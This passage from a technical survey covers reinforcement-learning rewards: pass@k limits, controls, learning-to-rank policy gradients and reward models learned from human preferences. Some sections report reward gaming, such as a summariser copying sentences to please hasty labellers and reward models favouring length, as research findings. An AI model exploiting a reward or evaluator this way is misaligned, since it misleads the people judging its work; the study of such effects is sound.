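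A loss of variety also contributes but isn't the whole cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, the trained model solved somewhat more problems, but still fewer than the starting model. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Those solutions came from outside the model, whereas a policy gradient can reward only what the policy samples.

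The reward still matters despite these results. A constant reward strengthens whatever is most likely, while a correctness reward favors right answers even when they are less likely. With a correctness reward and a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights the starting model's outputs toward right answers. The starting model solved 69% of the new problems with 256 attempts, so reweighting could have helped substantially, but six different algorithms achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

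Later work disputes that this is a general limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training with correct rewards, outperformed the starting model's best of 16 attempts on their arithmetic problems. But 16 attempts is a weak test, because the starting models in the pass@k experiments often needed many more to catch up. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training, better exploration or tasks with several rounds of feedback would change the result.

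### Controls for comparing two rewards

If a summariser trained on ROUGE and one trained on a reward model both improve by ten points, the two rewards might be equally informative, or neither might have mattered. A few additional runs and measurements can narrow the possibilities:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Constant reward | Reinforcing any sampled output produces the gain |
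| Random reward | Clipping, practice with the format or other side effects of training produce it |
| Second model family | The gain depends on one family's pretraining |
| Test items newer than the model | The model recalls memorised answers |
| Starting model with its best prompt and decoding | Training only adapts the model to the evaluation format |
| pass@k at large $k$ | The model only solves more often what it could already solve |

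The constant reward is informative only for algorithms without a baseline. With leave-one-out or GRPO, it leaves the policy unchanged, apart from the effect of any KL penalty or imitation loss, so testing those algorithms requires a random reward. Coin flips are the usual choice, but shuffling the real scores among the outputs for each prompt would match the real reward more closely, because it keeps the spread of the scores but removes their connection with quality. Results with random rewards also vary a good deal between runs, so a single run could succeed or fail by luck.

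Testing whether the reward caused the improvement requires both a clean test set and a second model family. Two companies may have trained their models on the same web pages, and a habit particular to one family, such as writing code, can help on new problems too.

Pass@k can't be used for summaries or conversation because no program can check whether a text is correct. Researchers could instead sample many outputs from the starting model, select the one with the highest reward, and ask people to compare it with a single output from the trained policy. If people like the selected output at least as much, training on the reward has probably made the policy produce good texts more reliably without extending what it can write.

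## How is a ranker trained against a ranking metric?

A policy gradient can train a ranker on the same metric engineers use to evaluate it. Researchers have used the simple structure of these metrics to help rankers learn more from each sampled ranking.

### DCG, NDCG and the trouble with sorting

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the value of the documents in a ranking and gives less credit to those lower down. NDCG divides the result by the DCG of the best possible order:

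$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{j}\frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}_j}-1}{\log_2(j+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}_j$ is the relevance label of the document in position $j$. Labels of 0, 1 and 2 give gains of 0, 1 and 3. Each gain is multiplied by a weight that depends on position, which is 100% for the first position, 63% for the second, 50% for the third and 29% for the tenth. If a ranker puts documents with labels 1, 2 and 0 in that order, DCG is $1+3\times0.631=2.89$. Swapping the first two would give the highest possible DCG, 3.63, so NDCG is $2.89/3.63=0.80$. Researchers often use NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten positions.

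A ranker that sorts by score gets no gradient from these metrics. Suppose the only relevant document scores 1.9 and an irrelevant one scores 2.0. Raising the relevant document's score to 1.99 leaves NDCG at 0.63. At 2.01 the documents swap places and NDCG jumps to 1. The derivative of NDCG with respect to the score is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

### A ranking of three documents

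The random draw that Singh and Joachims use instead of sorting follows the Plackett-Luce model. If document $d$ has score $s_d$, the probability of a ranking $r$ of $n$ documents is

$$\pi(r\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{r(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{s_{r(j)}}}$$

Each factor is the chance of picking the next document from those that remain. With only two documents, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

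Take documents A, B and C with weights $e^s$ of 2, 1 and 1, and suppose that only B is relevant. The last column gives the derivative of the order's log-probability with respect to B's score:

| Order | Probability | NDCG | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/4 | 0.631 | +0.25 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B, C, A | 1/12 | 1 | +0.75 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
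| C, B, A | 1/12 | 0.631 | +0.42 |

B comes first with probability 1/4, second with probability 1/3 and third with probability 5/12. The expected NDCG is therefore $0.25\times1+0.333\times0.631+0.417\times0.5\approx0.669$.

In the order A, C, B, document B had a 1/4 chance of being picked first and a 1/2 chance of being picked second, but was not picked either time, so the derivative is $-1/4-1/2=-0.75$. Multiplying the three columns in each row and adding the results gives a policy gradient of $+0.106$ for B's score. The same calculation gives $-0.059$ for A and $-0.048$ for C, so training raises B's score and lowers the other two. If B's weight doubled to 2, the expected NDCG would rise to 0.748.

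Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from a single sample can still have the wrong sign. If the policy draws the ranking A, C, B, the estimate for B is $0.5\times(-0.75)=-0.375$, which lowers the score of the only relevant document. With the expected NDCG as the baseline, the advantage is $-0.169$ and the estimate becomes $-0.169\times(-0.75)\approx+0.13$, which raises B's score.

Ten documents have about 3.6 million possible orders, so training has to rely on sampled orders. Sampling an order by picking documents one at a time is slow for long lists. Oosterhuis describes a faster method that adds independent Gumbel noise to every score and then sorts once. The resulting orders have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities, and drawing one takes about as long as sorting the list.

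### PG-Rank and fair exposure

Singh and Joachims's PG-Rank applies REINFORCE to a Plackett-Luce policy, with the average metric value for the query as the baseline. It also adds an entropy bonus, because a policy that converges on one order too early stops sampling others.

The test of PG-Rank used search data from Yahoo and scored the most probable order for each query. A linear PG-Rank model reached an NDCG@10 of 0.761, against 0.759 for RankSVM, a linear ranker that minimises a bound on the ranking error. A small neural network trained with PG-Rank reached 0.771, but an older method that uses boosted decision trees reached 0.790. The two linear models give the fairer comparison of training methods, and they differ by only 0.002. The trees may have scored higher because they suit this kind of data better than a network with 32 hidden units.

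A random policy can also spread attention more evenly than sorting can. Singh and Joachims describe ten job candidates, five men with an 89% chance each of being relevant to the employer and five women with an 88% chance each. Sorting puts all the men above all the women. If attention falls with position as the DCG discount does, the average man gets 85% more exposure than the average woman, though his chance of being relevant is only one percentage point higher. Shuffling all ten would equalise average exposure and lower the expected DCG by less than 0.2% (both figures calculated here, with relevance as the gain).

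Fair-PG-Rank builds this concern into the reward. The exposure $v_\pi(d)$ of a document is the attention it can expect, averaged over the policy's rankings, and its merit $M_d$ is a function of its relevance. For any two documents where $i$ has at least as much merit as $j$, the constraint is

$$\frac{v_\pi(i)}{M_i}\le\frac{v_\pi(j)}{M_j}$$

The inequality runs in one direction only. An exact match between exposure and merit is often impossible, for example when one document is relevant and the others are nearly worthless, since the worthless ones have to stand somewhere. The constraint merely stops the better document from getting more than its share. A version for groups uses average exposure and average merit, and training maximises

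$$\text{expected NDCG}-\lambda\max\left(0,\ \frac{v_\pi(G_1)}{M_{G_1}}-\frac{v_\pi(G_0)}{M_{G_0}}\right)$$

where $G_1$ is the group with more merit. Exposure is an average over sampled rankings, just as expected NDCG is, so the same log-probability trick gives its gradient. In the job example, the sorted order has a disparity of 0.30 and the shuffled policy has none.

Singh and Joachims also built an artificial dataset in which relevance was the sum of two features, but the second feature always read zero for a minority group. A ranker that relied on it would underrate the minority. As they increased $\lambda$, Fair-PG-Rank put less weight on the faulty feature. A rival method, which first estimated relevance and then corrected the rankings for fairness, produced less fair rankings as $\lambda$ rose because its relevance estimates already contained the error. Fair-PG-Rank avoided this only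 because its training labels gave the true relevance of the minority documents.

### What PL-Rank calculates instead of sampling

With plain REINFORCE, a good document at the top also reinforces the placement of every document below it. Oosterhuis first corrects this by crediting each placement only with the reward from its own position down.

His PL-Rank method also uses the relevance labels of documents that never reached the top of a sampled ranking. From these, the training program can work out what a document would have earned in a position that another document took. Let $\theta_k$ be the credit for position $k$, $\rho_d$ the value of document $d$, and $y$ a sampled ranking. The better of two PL-Rank estimators moves the score of $d$ in proportion to

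$$\sum_{k>\operatorname{rank}(d)}\theta_k\rho_{y_k}+\sum_{k\le\operatorname{rank}(d)}\pi(d\mid y_{1:k-1})\Big(\theta_k\rho_d-\sum_{x\ge k}\theta_x\rho_{y_x}\Big)$$

The first sum is the reward earned after $d$ was placed. The second sum has one term for each pick at which $d$ was still available. Each term is the probability of picking $d$ at that point, multiplied by the difference between the reward $d$ would have earned there and the reward the sampled ranking earned from that position onwards.

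Suppose that only the top position counts in the example with A, B and C. If the policy draws A first, the reward is zero and REINFORCE without a baseline leaves the scores unchanged. PL-Rank raises B's score by $0.25\times(1-0)=0.25$, because B had a 1/4 chance of being drawn first and would have earned a reward of 1. If the policy draws B first, REINFORCE raises B's score by 0.75, while PL-Rank keeps B's score the same and lowers A's by 0.5 and C's by 0.25. On average both methods raise B's score by 0.1875, but the variance of PL-Rank's estimate for B is one-ninth that of REINFORCE.

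Oosterhuis trained small neural networks on three collections of search data with roughly 30,000 queries each. The table gives the DCG@5 that each method reached in the same training time:

| Method | Yahoo, 100 min | MSLR, 120 min | Istella, 200 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.03 | 8.21 | 18.75 |
| Credit from each position downwards | 11.31 | 8.33 | 19.23 |
| PL-Rank (better version) | 11.42 | 8.39 | 19.38 |
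| LambdaLoss | 11.11 | 7.80 | 18.75 |

Most of the gain over REINFORCE came from the simple change in credit. REINFORCE needed about 1,000 sampled rankings per query to come near the best result, while the corrected version needed about 100. However, the REINFORCE formula in this comparison has no baseline, so adding the one PG-Rank uses might narrow the gap.

PL-Rank requires known labels and a metric that sums a separate contribution from each document. If a language model writes an answer from the top five documents together and the reward is the answer's quality, nobody can calculate what an unused document would have added to the reward, but a plain policy gradient still works.

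### Surrogates that need no policy gradient

LambdaLoss, in the last row of the table, belongs to an older family of methods that replace the metric with a function that has a useful gradient. Its predecessor, LambdaRank, compares documents in pairs and penalises the ranker when the less relevant one scores higher. Oosterhuis explains that LambdaRank weights each pair by how much DCG would change if the two documents swapped places. Moving the only relevant document from second place to first raises DCG by 0.37, while moving it from third to second raises it by 0.13, so the first swap gets almost three times the weight.

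ApproxNDCG and SoftRank smooth the ranks themselves. One way to do this is to count, for each document, how many others are likely to stand above it. In *RE3RANK*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) use such a count for a smooth version of recall, the share of relevant documents that reach the top of the list:

$$\text{soft rank}(d)=1+\sum_{z\ne d}\sigma\left(\frac{s_z-s_d}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. With $\tau=1$, document B in the example has a soft rank of $1+0.667+0.5=2.17$, which is also its exact average position under the Plackett-Luce model. But the DCG discount at position 2.17 is 0.60, while the expected NDCG is 0.67, because the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. A ranker trained on the smooth version therefore optimises something close to the metric, and the two may have different best solutions.

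In Oosterhuis's experiments, LambdaLoss improved quickly but levelled off below the best policy gradients. The test may have put LambdaLoss at a disadvantage, since he had to adapt a method for sorted rankings to random ones. Surrogate losses are also practical because even a document at rank 300 can get a direct gradient without a lucky sample. The case for a policy gradient is fairly modest when the labels are known and the metric is NDCG, but much stronger when the reward has no smooth substitute.

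### A language model as the scorer

PG-Rank and PL-Rank were tested on numerical features that describe how well a document matches a query. Neural PG-RANK (2023) instead trains a language model that takes the text itself as input. The model encodes the query and each document as separate vectors and scores the document by their dot product. A Plackett-Luce policy then samples rankings from the scores. The reward is NDCG@10, and the choice of document at each position is credited with the reward from that position downwards. The baseline is the average reward of the other rankings sampled for the same query.

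Training started from SBERT and TAS-B, two small text encoders that already worked well on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages. Developers normally train such encoders with carefully chosen irrelevant passages and scores from a stronger teacher model. Neural PG-RANK needs no teacher, and it needs irrelevant passages from only one source. But both starting models had already been trained with the more elaborate methods, so the experiment doesn't show that a ranker can do without those methods.

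The main test was reranking, in which the model orders about 1,000 candidates per query that another system has already found. The table gives NDCG@10 before and after six passes through the MS MARCO training data:

| Test | SBERT | TAS-B |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, reranking | 0.892 → 0.987 | 0.893 → 0.982 |
| TREC-DL 2019, reranking | 0.743 → 0.742 | 0.749 → 0.741 |
| HotpotQA, reranking | 0.747 → 0.902 | 0.785 → 0.900 |
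| SciFact, reranking | 0.597 → 0.316 | 0.579 → 0.410 |
| Average of 14 other datasets, reranking | 0.579 → 0.539 | 0.582 → 0.553 |
| MS MARCO, search of all 8.8 million passages | 0.434 → 0.416 | 0.407 → 0.401 |

The result looks almost perfect in the training domain. On other datasets, the model improved greatly on HotpotQA and somewhat on Natural Questions, two question-answering datasets based on Wikipedia, but got much worse on scientific and financial texts. The average over the other datasets fell, and fell further between the second and sixth passes.

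The near-perfect score also deserves some suspicion. MS MARCO has about one labelled relevant passage per query, although many more of its passages may answer the question. The testers added that passage to candidates from a strong search system. A ranker could do well by learning what sets labelled passages apart from the others, even if some of the others are just as useful. On TREC-DL 2019, a variant of MS MARCO with about 95 relevant passages per query, the training made no difference. TREC-DL 2019 has only 43 queries, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but a gain as large as the one on MS MARCO would have been hard to miss.

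The experiment also had no run that trained the same encoders on the same candidates with an ordinary pairwise loss. The 0.095 gain may therefore come largely from training on this kind of candidate list, and the experiment doesn't show how much using NDCG as the reward added.

Another weakness appeared when the SBERT version had to search the full collection. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it lost only 0.024 at reranking but fell from 0.774 to 0.358 at full search. This is probably because the policy trained only on passages that another system had shortlisted, so training never penalized it for giving high scores to the millions of passages that system would have excluded.

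### Language models that write out a ranking

A larger language model can read all the candidates together, reason about them in writing, and then list their identifiers in order. The policy is then an ordinary text generator and doesn't use the Plackett-Luce formula. A program reads the list and calculates a reward from the relevance labels, and GRPO compares the rewards of several outputs for the same query.

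The systems differ in what they reward. Rank-R1 gives credit when the document the model picks as best matches the labelled one. REARANK uses NDCG plus a reward for correct format, since a written list can omit or repeat a document. ReasonRank's multi-view reward scores the ranking in more than one way.

Suppose that a query has two equally relevant documents and that the model writes four rankings. The table shows the GRPO advantages under three rewards, counting either document as a correct best match. The last column adds recall@3, the share of the relevant documents in the top three, to NDCG:

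| Positions of the relevant documents | Best-document match | NDCG | NDCG + recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | +1.00 | +1.36 | +1.28 |
| 1 and 10 | +1.00 | +0.37 | −0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.00 | −0.37 | +0.60 |
| 2 and 10 | −1.00 | −1.36 | −1.28 |

The best-document reward gives the first and second rankings the same score. This hardly matters if the user reads only one result, and labeling takes little work because people need to identify only one good document per query. NDCG gives all four rankings different scores. Adding recall reverses the order of the middle two, so the policy learns to put both documents near the top even if neither comes first. That would suit a system that passes three documents to a language model, which needs both facts, though their order may not matter. A format reward makes no difference once every output has the right format, because GRPO subtracts any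 reward that all the outputs share.

With all three rewards, the entire output receives a single advantage. Training on NDCG therefore reinforces the second ranking's placement of eight irrelevant documents in positions 2 to 9 along with its good choice at the top. Rank-GRPO instead assigns credit to each rank, a correction much like the one Oosterhuis made to REINFORCE.

GroupRank has the model write scores for a group of documents. NDCG within a group depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could get a high reward by giving every good document the maximum score and every bad one the minimum. Merging several groups into one list would then leave many documents tied at the top. GroupRank's reward includes a term that discourages extreme scores, which should help keep scores comparable between groups.

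Yan and colleagues ran several of these systems on the same 50 candidates per question across nine datasets. The search system's original order had an average NDCG@10 of 70.3 (out of 100). REARANK reached 71.2, GroupRank 74.0 and ReasonRank 76.0, each with about seven billion parameters. These differences may have little to do with the rewards, because the systems also differ in their training data and in how they present the candidates. A model from the company Jina with only 0.6 billion parameters, which scores all the candidates in one pass and generates no text, reached 76.5. Yan and colleagues were comparing the systems with their own, but the result still makes it doubtful that written reasoning is worth the extra computation for this task.

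### When the sampled rankings are all alike

RE3RANK, built by Yan and colleagues, uses a language model's written reasoning to rank candidates without having the model write a ranked list. One model, the generator, reads the question and candidates and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A second model, the scorer, reads the question, candidates and reasoning. Each candidate's score is the amount of attention that two selected parts of the scorer direct to it from the reasoning text. The four-billion-parameter version averaged 82.2.

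They also tried to train the generator with GRPO and PPO. They froze a trained scorer and used the NDCG@10 of its ranking as the reward for each reasoning text. Across all training questions, the generator's greedy text already had an average reward of 0.920, and the best of eight samples averaged only 0.019 higher. In 73% of the groups of eight, every sample had the same reward, so those groups would have given GRPO no training signal.

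Yan and colleagues therefore kept only the 6,633 questions on which the greedy text had a reward below 0.9. Only 18% of these groups were tied, and the best of eight samples beat the greedy text by 0.093. Yet with both GRPO and PPO, the reward stayed around 0.60 through 200 updates while the policy drifted slowly from its starting model. Average NDCG@10 on the nine datasets was 81.83 before this training, 81.77 after GRPO and 81.90 after PPO.

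Most of the remaining groups had a usable signal, so tied rewards can't explain this result. Yan and colleagues suggest that a text that helps on one question may not contain a habit that helps on others. They also point out that the scorer had learned to read only the starting model's style, so texts written in new ways had little chance of earning a reward. Even the best of eight texts earned only 0.684 on these questions, so the scorer probably caused many of the errors.

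The training was also short. GRPO used 16 questions per update, so it trained on at most 3,200 questions, fewer than half of those available. PPO used 128 per update and did not do noticeably better, which makes the lack of data a less convincing explanation.

Joint training of both models, which used a straight-through estimator instead of a policy gradient, did a little better, at 82.23. The scorer reads the tokens that the generator wrote, but the gradient calculation treats each token as an adjustable mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The gradient then gives a direction of improvement for every token, whereas GRPO provides one number for the whole text. The estimate is biased, because changing one word would also have changed the words after it, and the method requires a differentiable scorer. The comparison with GRPO is also confounded, because only joint training could adapt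 the scorer to the new texts.

### Credit for documents that only reach the shortlist

A large search or recommendation system can't run a ranker that needs a lot of compute on millions of items, so an early ranker that needs less compute first picks a shortlist of $K$ candidates. A better late ranker then chooses and orders the ones that users see. The early ranker's reward comes only from the late ranker's final list, so it is hard to tell which of the early ranker's choices contributed to it.

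Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking*, start from the plain policy gradient, which multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the entire shortlist. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 items from 1,000, and training observes one of them per query. Every item on the shortlist also gets credit when any one of them succeeds. Their alternative uses the probability that the successful item $a$ appears on any shortlist at all:

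$$\nabla\log\pi(\mathcal{A})\cdot r\quad\longrightarrow\quad\nabla\log\Big(\sum_{\mathcal{A}'\ni a}\pi(\mathcal{A}')\Big)\cdot r$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the shortlist that the policy drew and the sum runs over all shortlists that contain $a$.

Suppose A, B and C again have weights 2, 1 and 1, and the early ranker chooses two of them. It picks A and B, the late ranker shows B, and the user likes it, for a reward of 1. The plain gradient changes the scores of A, B and C by $+0.23$, $+0.45$ and $-0.68$, which raises A's score even though the user never saw A. The new gradient changes them by $-0.17$, $+0.49$ and $-0.32$. A's score now falls slightly because A competes with B for a place.

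This estimate is biased, since it ignores how the rest of the shortlist affected B's chance of being shown. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that training with it still puts the best $K$ items on the shortlist if the late ranker doesn't favour worse items too strongly. Roughly, when one item is twice as good as another, the late ranker must not favour the worse one by a factor of two or more. Even a late ranker that chooses at random meets this condition. The proof also assumes that a user's response to one item doesn't depend on the others shown, which rules out rewards for variety.

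In their experiments on synthetic data and on KuaiRec, a recommendation dataset, the new gradient made training faster and more stable, especially with large shortlists. They also found a version that needs less computation and often suffices when the early ranker uses a single scoring model. It replaces an item's probability of reaching the shortlist with its probability of being picked first, which is one factor of the Plackett-Luce formula.

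## Is text better when its reward was learned from preferences?

In summarisation experiments from 2019 and 2020, people preferred summaries optimised for a learned reward over those optimised for ROUGE. In 2025, BLEU worked nearly as well as a modern reward model for training chat models. That result depended heavily on the reference texts, many of which came from other language models.

### Ratings of translations

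A learned reward can only work if people judge outputs with some consistency. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied this for machine translation in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, people judge the system's translations but don't supply better ones. Earlier researchers had simulated such judgements, for instance by adding human-like errors to BLEU scores. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to show that reinforcement learning also works with judgements from real people. They argue that its success depends on how reliable the judgements are, partly because a reward model fitted to unreliable judgements predicts new ones badly.

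Real feedback can be too noisy to use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites an e-commerce site where noise in users' feedback on translations prevented the system from learning. It also considers whether people judge more reliably on a five-point scale or by choosing between two outputs, and criticises researchers for promoting pairwise choices for summarisation without evaluating their reliability. That criticism is overstated, because the two best-known summarisation studies of the time both published agreement rates, although the rates in one were low enough to cause problems.

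### A policy that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported that study in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In early trials, they found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four texts instead. Their reward model gives option $b$ a probability of $e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$ of being picked, the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two items to four. They then used PPO with a KL penalty to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters.

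In one task, a model was trained to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way, and 5,000 human choices were enough to learn a useful reward. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's for 88% of passages, and to those of a policy rewarded by a sentiment classifier for 77%. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews to tell satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones, and cheerful fiction differs from a good product review. The learned reward probably did better largely because the human choices were about the task itself.

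Ziegler and colleagues also used the classifier to measure how much worse a policy performs when its reward is learned from choices. They simulated a perfectly consistent labeller by always choosing the continuation with the higher classifier score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, a policy trained on the resulting reward model scored nearly as high on the classifier as one trained on the classifier directly. So learning the reward from choices lowers the classifier score only slightly when the choices are consistent.

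Human choices about summaries were much less consistent. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and with their hired labellers on 46%, where guessing would give 25%. After 60,000 labels, the trained policy had these results:

| Measure | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the imitation model's summary | 97% | 80% |
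| Preferred to the human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The policy had learned to pick sentences and copy them with some skill. It opened 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The imitation model paraphrased badly and often mixed up names, so only 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate.

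Labellers preferred the copies to human references by a wider margin than accuracy explains. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked only whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, which is much quicker than judging a paraphrase. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Labellers also preferred the copying policy 80% of the time over a second policy, which started from the imitation model and copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences.

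The same labelling service supplied the training data and the final judgements, so the 96% win over human references shows that the policy had learned what these labellers chose, which wasn't quite what the researchers had wanted. On Reddit posts, the copying policy had a lower average ROUGE score than the imitation model (11.2 against 11.9). In this case, a fixed metric helped reveal a problem with the human data.

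### One summariser trained on ROUGE and on ratings

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) trained a summariser on ROUGE for comparison, which none of the experiments above did. It used an existing collection of human ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one reference summary and four from different systems, and five people had rated each summary from −1 to 1.

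ROUGE was known to rank whole systems fairly well when its scores were averaged over many documents. Policy-gradient training requires ranking different summaries of the same document, which ROUGE did badly. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, and BLEU and METEOR did little better. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the two best for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L would have identified as good met this definition.

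The learned reward is computed from the article and the summary, without a reference summary. The language model BERT turns both texts into vectors, and a small network trained on human ratings turns the vectors into a score. On held-out data, the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it classified as good were good. Training the network to order pairs of summaries worked slightly better than training it to predict the ratings, which gave a correlation of 0.49.

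They then took a summariser that first selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them. Policy-gradient training affects only the selection. They trained one version with the original ROUGE reward and another with the learned reward, and asked three people to rate the summaries of 20 articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles with the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
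| ROUGE | 38.5 | 1.75 | 3 of 20 |
| Learned from ratings | 37.5 | 2.20 | 15 of 20 |

The sample is small, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. Length is unlikely to explain the split, because Böhm and colleagues stopped the new version's summaries at roughly the length of the original system's.

The two rewards also scored new sentences differently. The ROUGE version compared each new sentence separately with the corresponding sentence of the reference. The learned version scored the whole summary with and without the new sentence and used the difference, so its score could reflect whether the sentence repeated an earlier one. Six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned version's. A ROUGE reward calculated from the same kind of difference might have avoided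 some of that repetition, so learning the reward from preferences may not explain the whole gap.

In a second experiment, Böhm and colleagues compared a different summariser trained on the learned reward with two systems trained on ROUGE. Its summaries averaged 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.27 and 1.66 for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence about the reward because the systems differ in other ways. The winning system also earned a bonus of 0.5 for each sentence it took from the first three in the article. Ziegler's labellers preferred those opening sentences even to the trained policy's summaries, so this hand-written bonus may have helped considerably.

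### Reddit summaries with better labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labelling problem that Ziegler's team had found. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77% on two-way choices. Copying was no longer a problem. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the imitation model.

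Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times as large, the figure was 43%, and for a policy with 6.7 billion parameters it was about 70%. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries received the top score, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the references.

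The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. To separate length from other qualities, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the labellers' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=a_i-a_j+b\,\log\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the policy that wrote summary $i$, $\ell_i$ is the summary's length and $b$ measures how much length matters. Setting the last term to zero predicts what labellers would choose if both summaries were equally long. Suppose that a policy wins 70% of comparisons, its summaries are 25% longer and $b$ is 1. The log-odds of winning fall from 0.85 to $0.85-\log 1.25\approx0.62$, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%.

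The actual correction was about that large. At equal length, labellers would still have preferred the larger policy to the references about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the imitation model. The correction may be too strong, because a longer summary can include something important that a shorter one leaves out, and the policy improved most on coverage.

These results show that preference training improved on imitation of the Reddit references, but not that it was the best use of the labellers' time. The labellers could instead have spent thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but the researchers considered that experiment too expensive.

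### How often ROUGE and the reward model agreed with people

To find out which scores could guide a policy, the researchers took pairs of summaries that one model had written for the same post. This matches what a policy gradient does, since it compares samples from a single policy. The table shows how often each score favoured the summary that a labeller preferred, with 50% expected from guessing:

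| Score | 1.3B imitation model | 6.7B imitation model | 6.7B policy trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Amount of copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

On the imitation models' summaries, ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time, and the reward model matched them about 70% of the time. On the trained policy's summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance, and choosing the longer summary would have matched labellers' preferences more often.

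The reward model's agreement with labellers fell by about as many percentage points as ROUGE's. Labellers also agreed less with one another, presumably because the trained policy's summaries of a post were more alike in quality. The reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed among themselves, but ROUGE had started so close to chance that the drop left it with no useful signal. If these rates carry over to training, ROUGE would help only with the early improvements.

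The reward model also transferred to summaries of news articles, which weren't in its training data. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

### Optimising each score further

The researchers compared ROUGE and the reward models as objectives using best-of-N sampling rather than a policy gradient. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller imitation model and kept the one with the highest score, which labellers then compared with the reference summary. As the number of samples grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner and at a substantially lower level than those chosen by the reward models, then declined much faster.

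Best-of-N has an advantage for such a comparison. It uses only the order of the scores, so the result doesn't depend on the units of the reward, which would otherwise affect the balance with a KL penalty. It also stays fairly close to the starting model. Its KL divergence is

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 6.6 for 2,048 samples, while the final PPO policies reached 14 and 18. Stiennon and colleagues report that best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same. The ranking of the two objectives therefore probably holds for policy gradients too, but they didn't train a policy on ROUGE to confirm it.

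ROUGE also has a built-in ceiling, because the reference itself has the highest possible score and labellers liked the larger policy's summaries better.

The researchers used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of PPO policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. At first, labellers liked the summaries better. As the policies moved further from the starting model, labellers' preference for the summaries fell, even though their predicted quality kept rising. Both rewards led to over-optimisation, but summaries improved more with the reward model before they got worse.

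In tests on altered summaries, the larger reward model scored the original higher than a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. But when people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the shorter version higher only about two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller reward model also tended to score a reference summary higher with "What should I do?" added, even for posts that told a story and didn't ask for advice. It had probably learned that Reddit posts often end with a request for advice.

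### BLEU as a reward for chat models

By 2025, research on general-purpose models had largely moved from ROUGE and BLEU rewards to reward models. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU as a reward again and found that it did surprisingly well.

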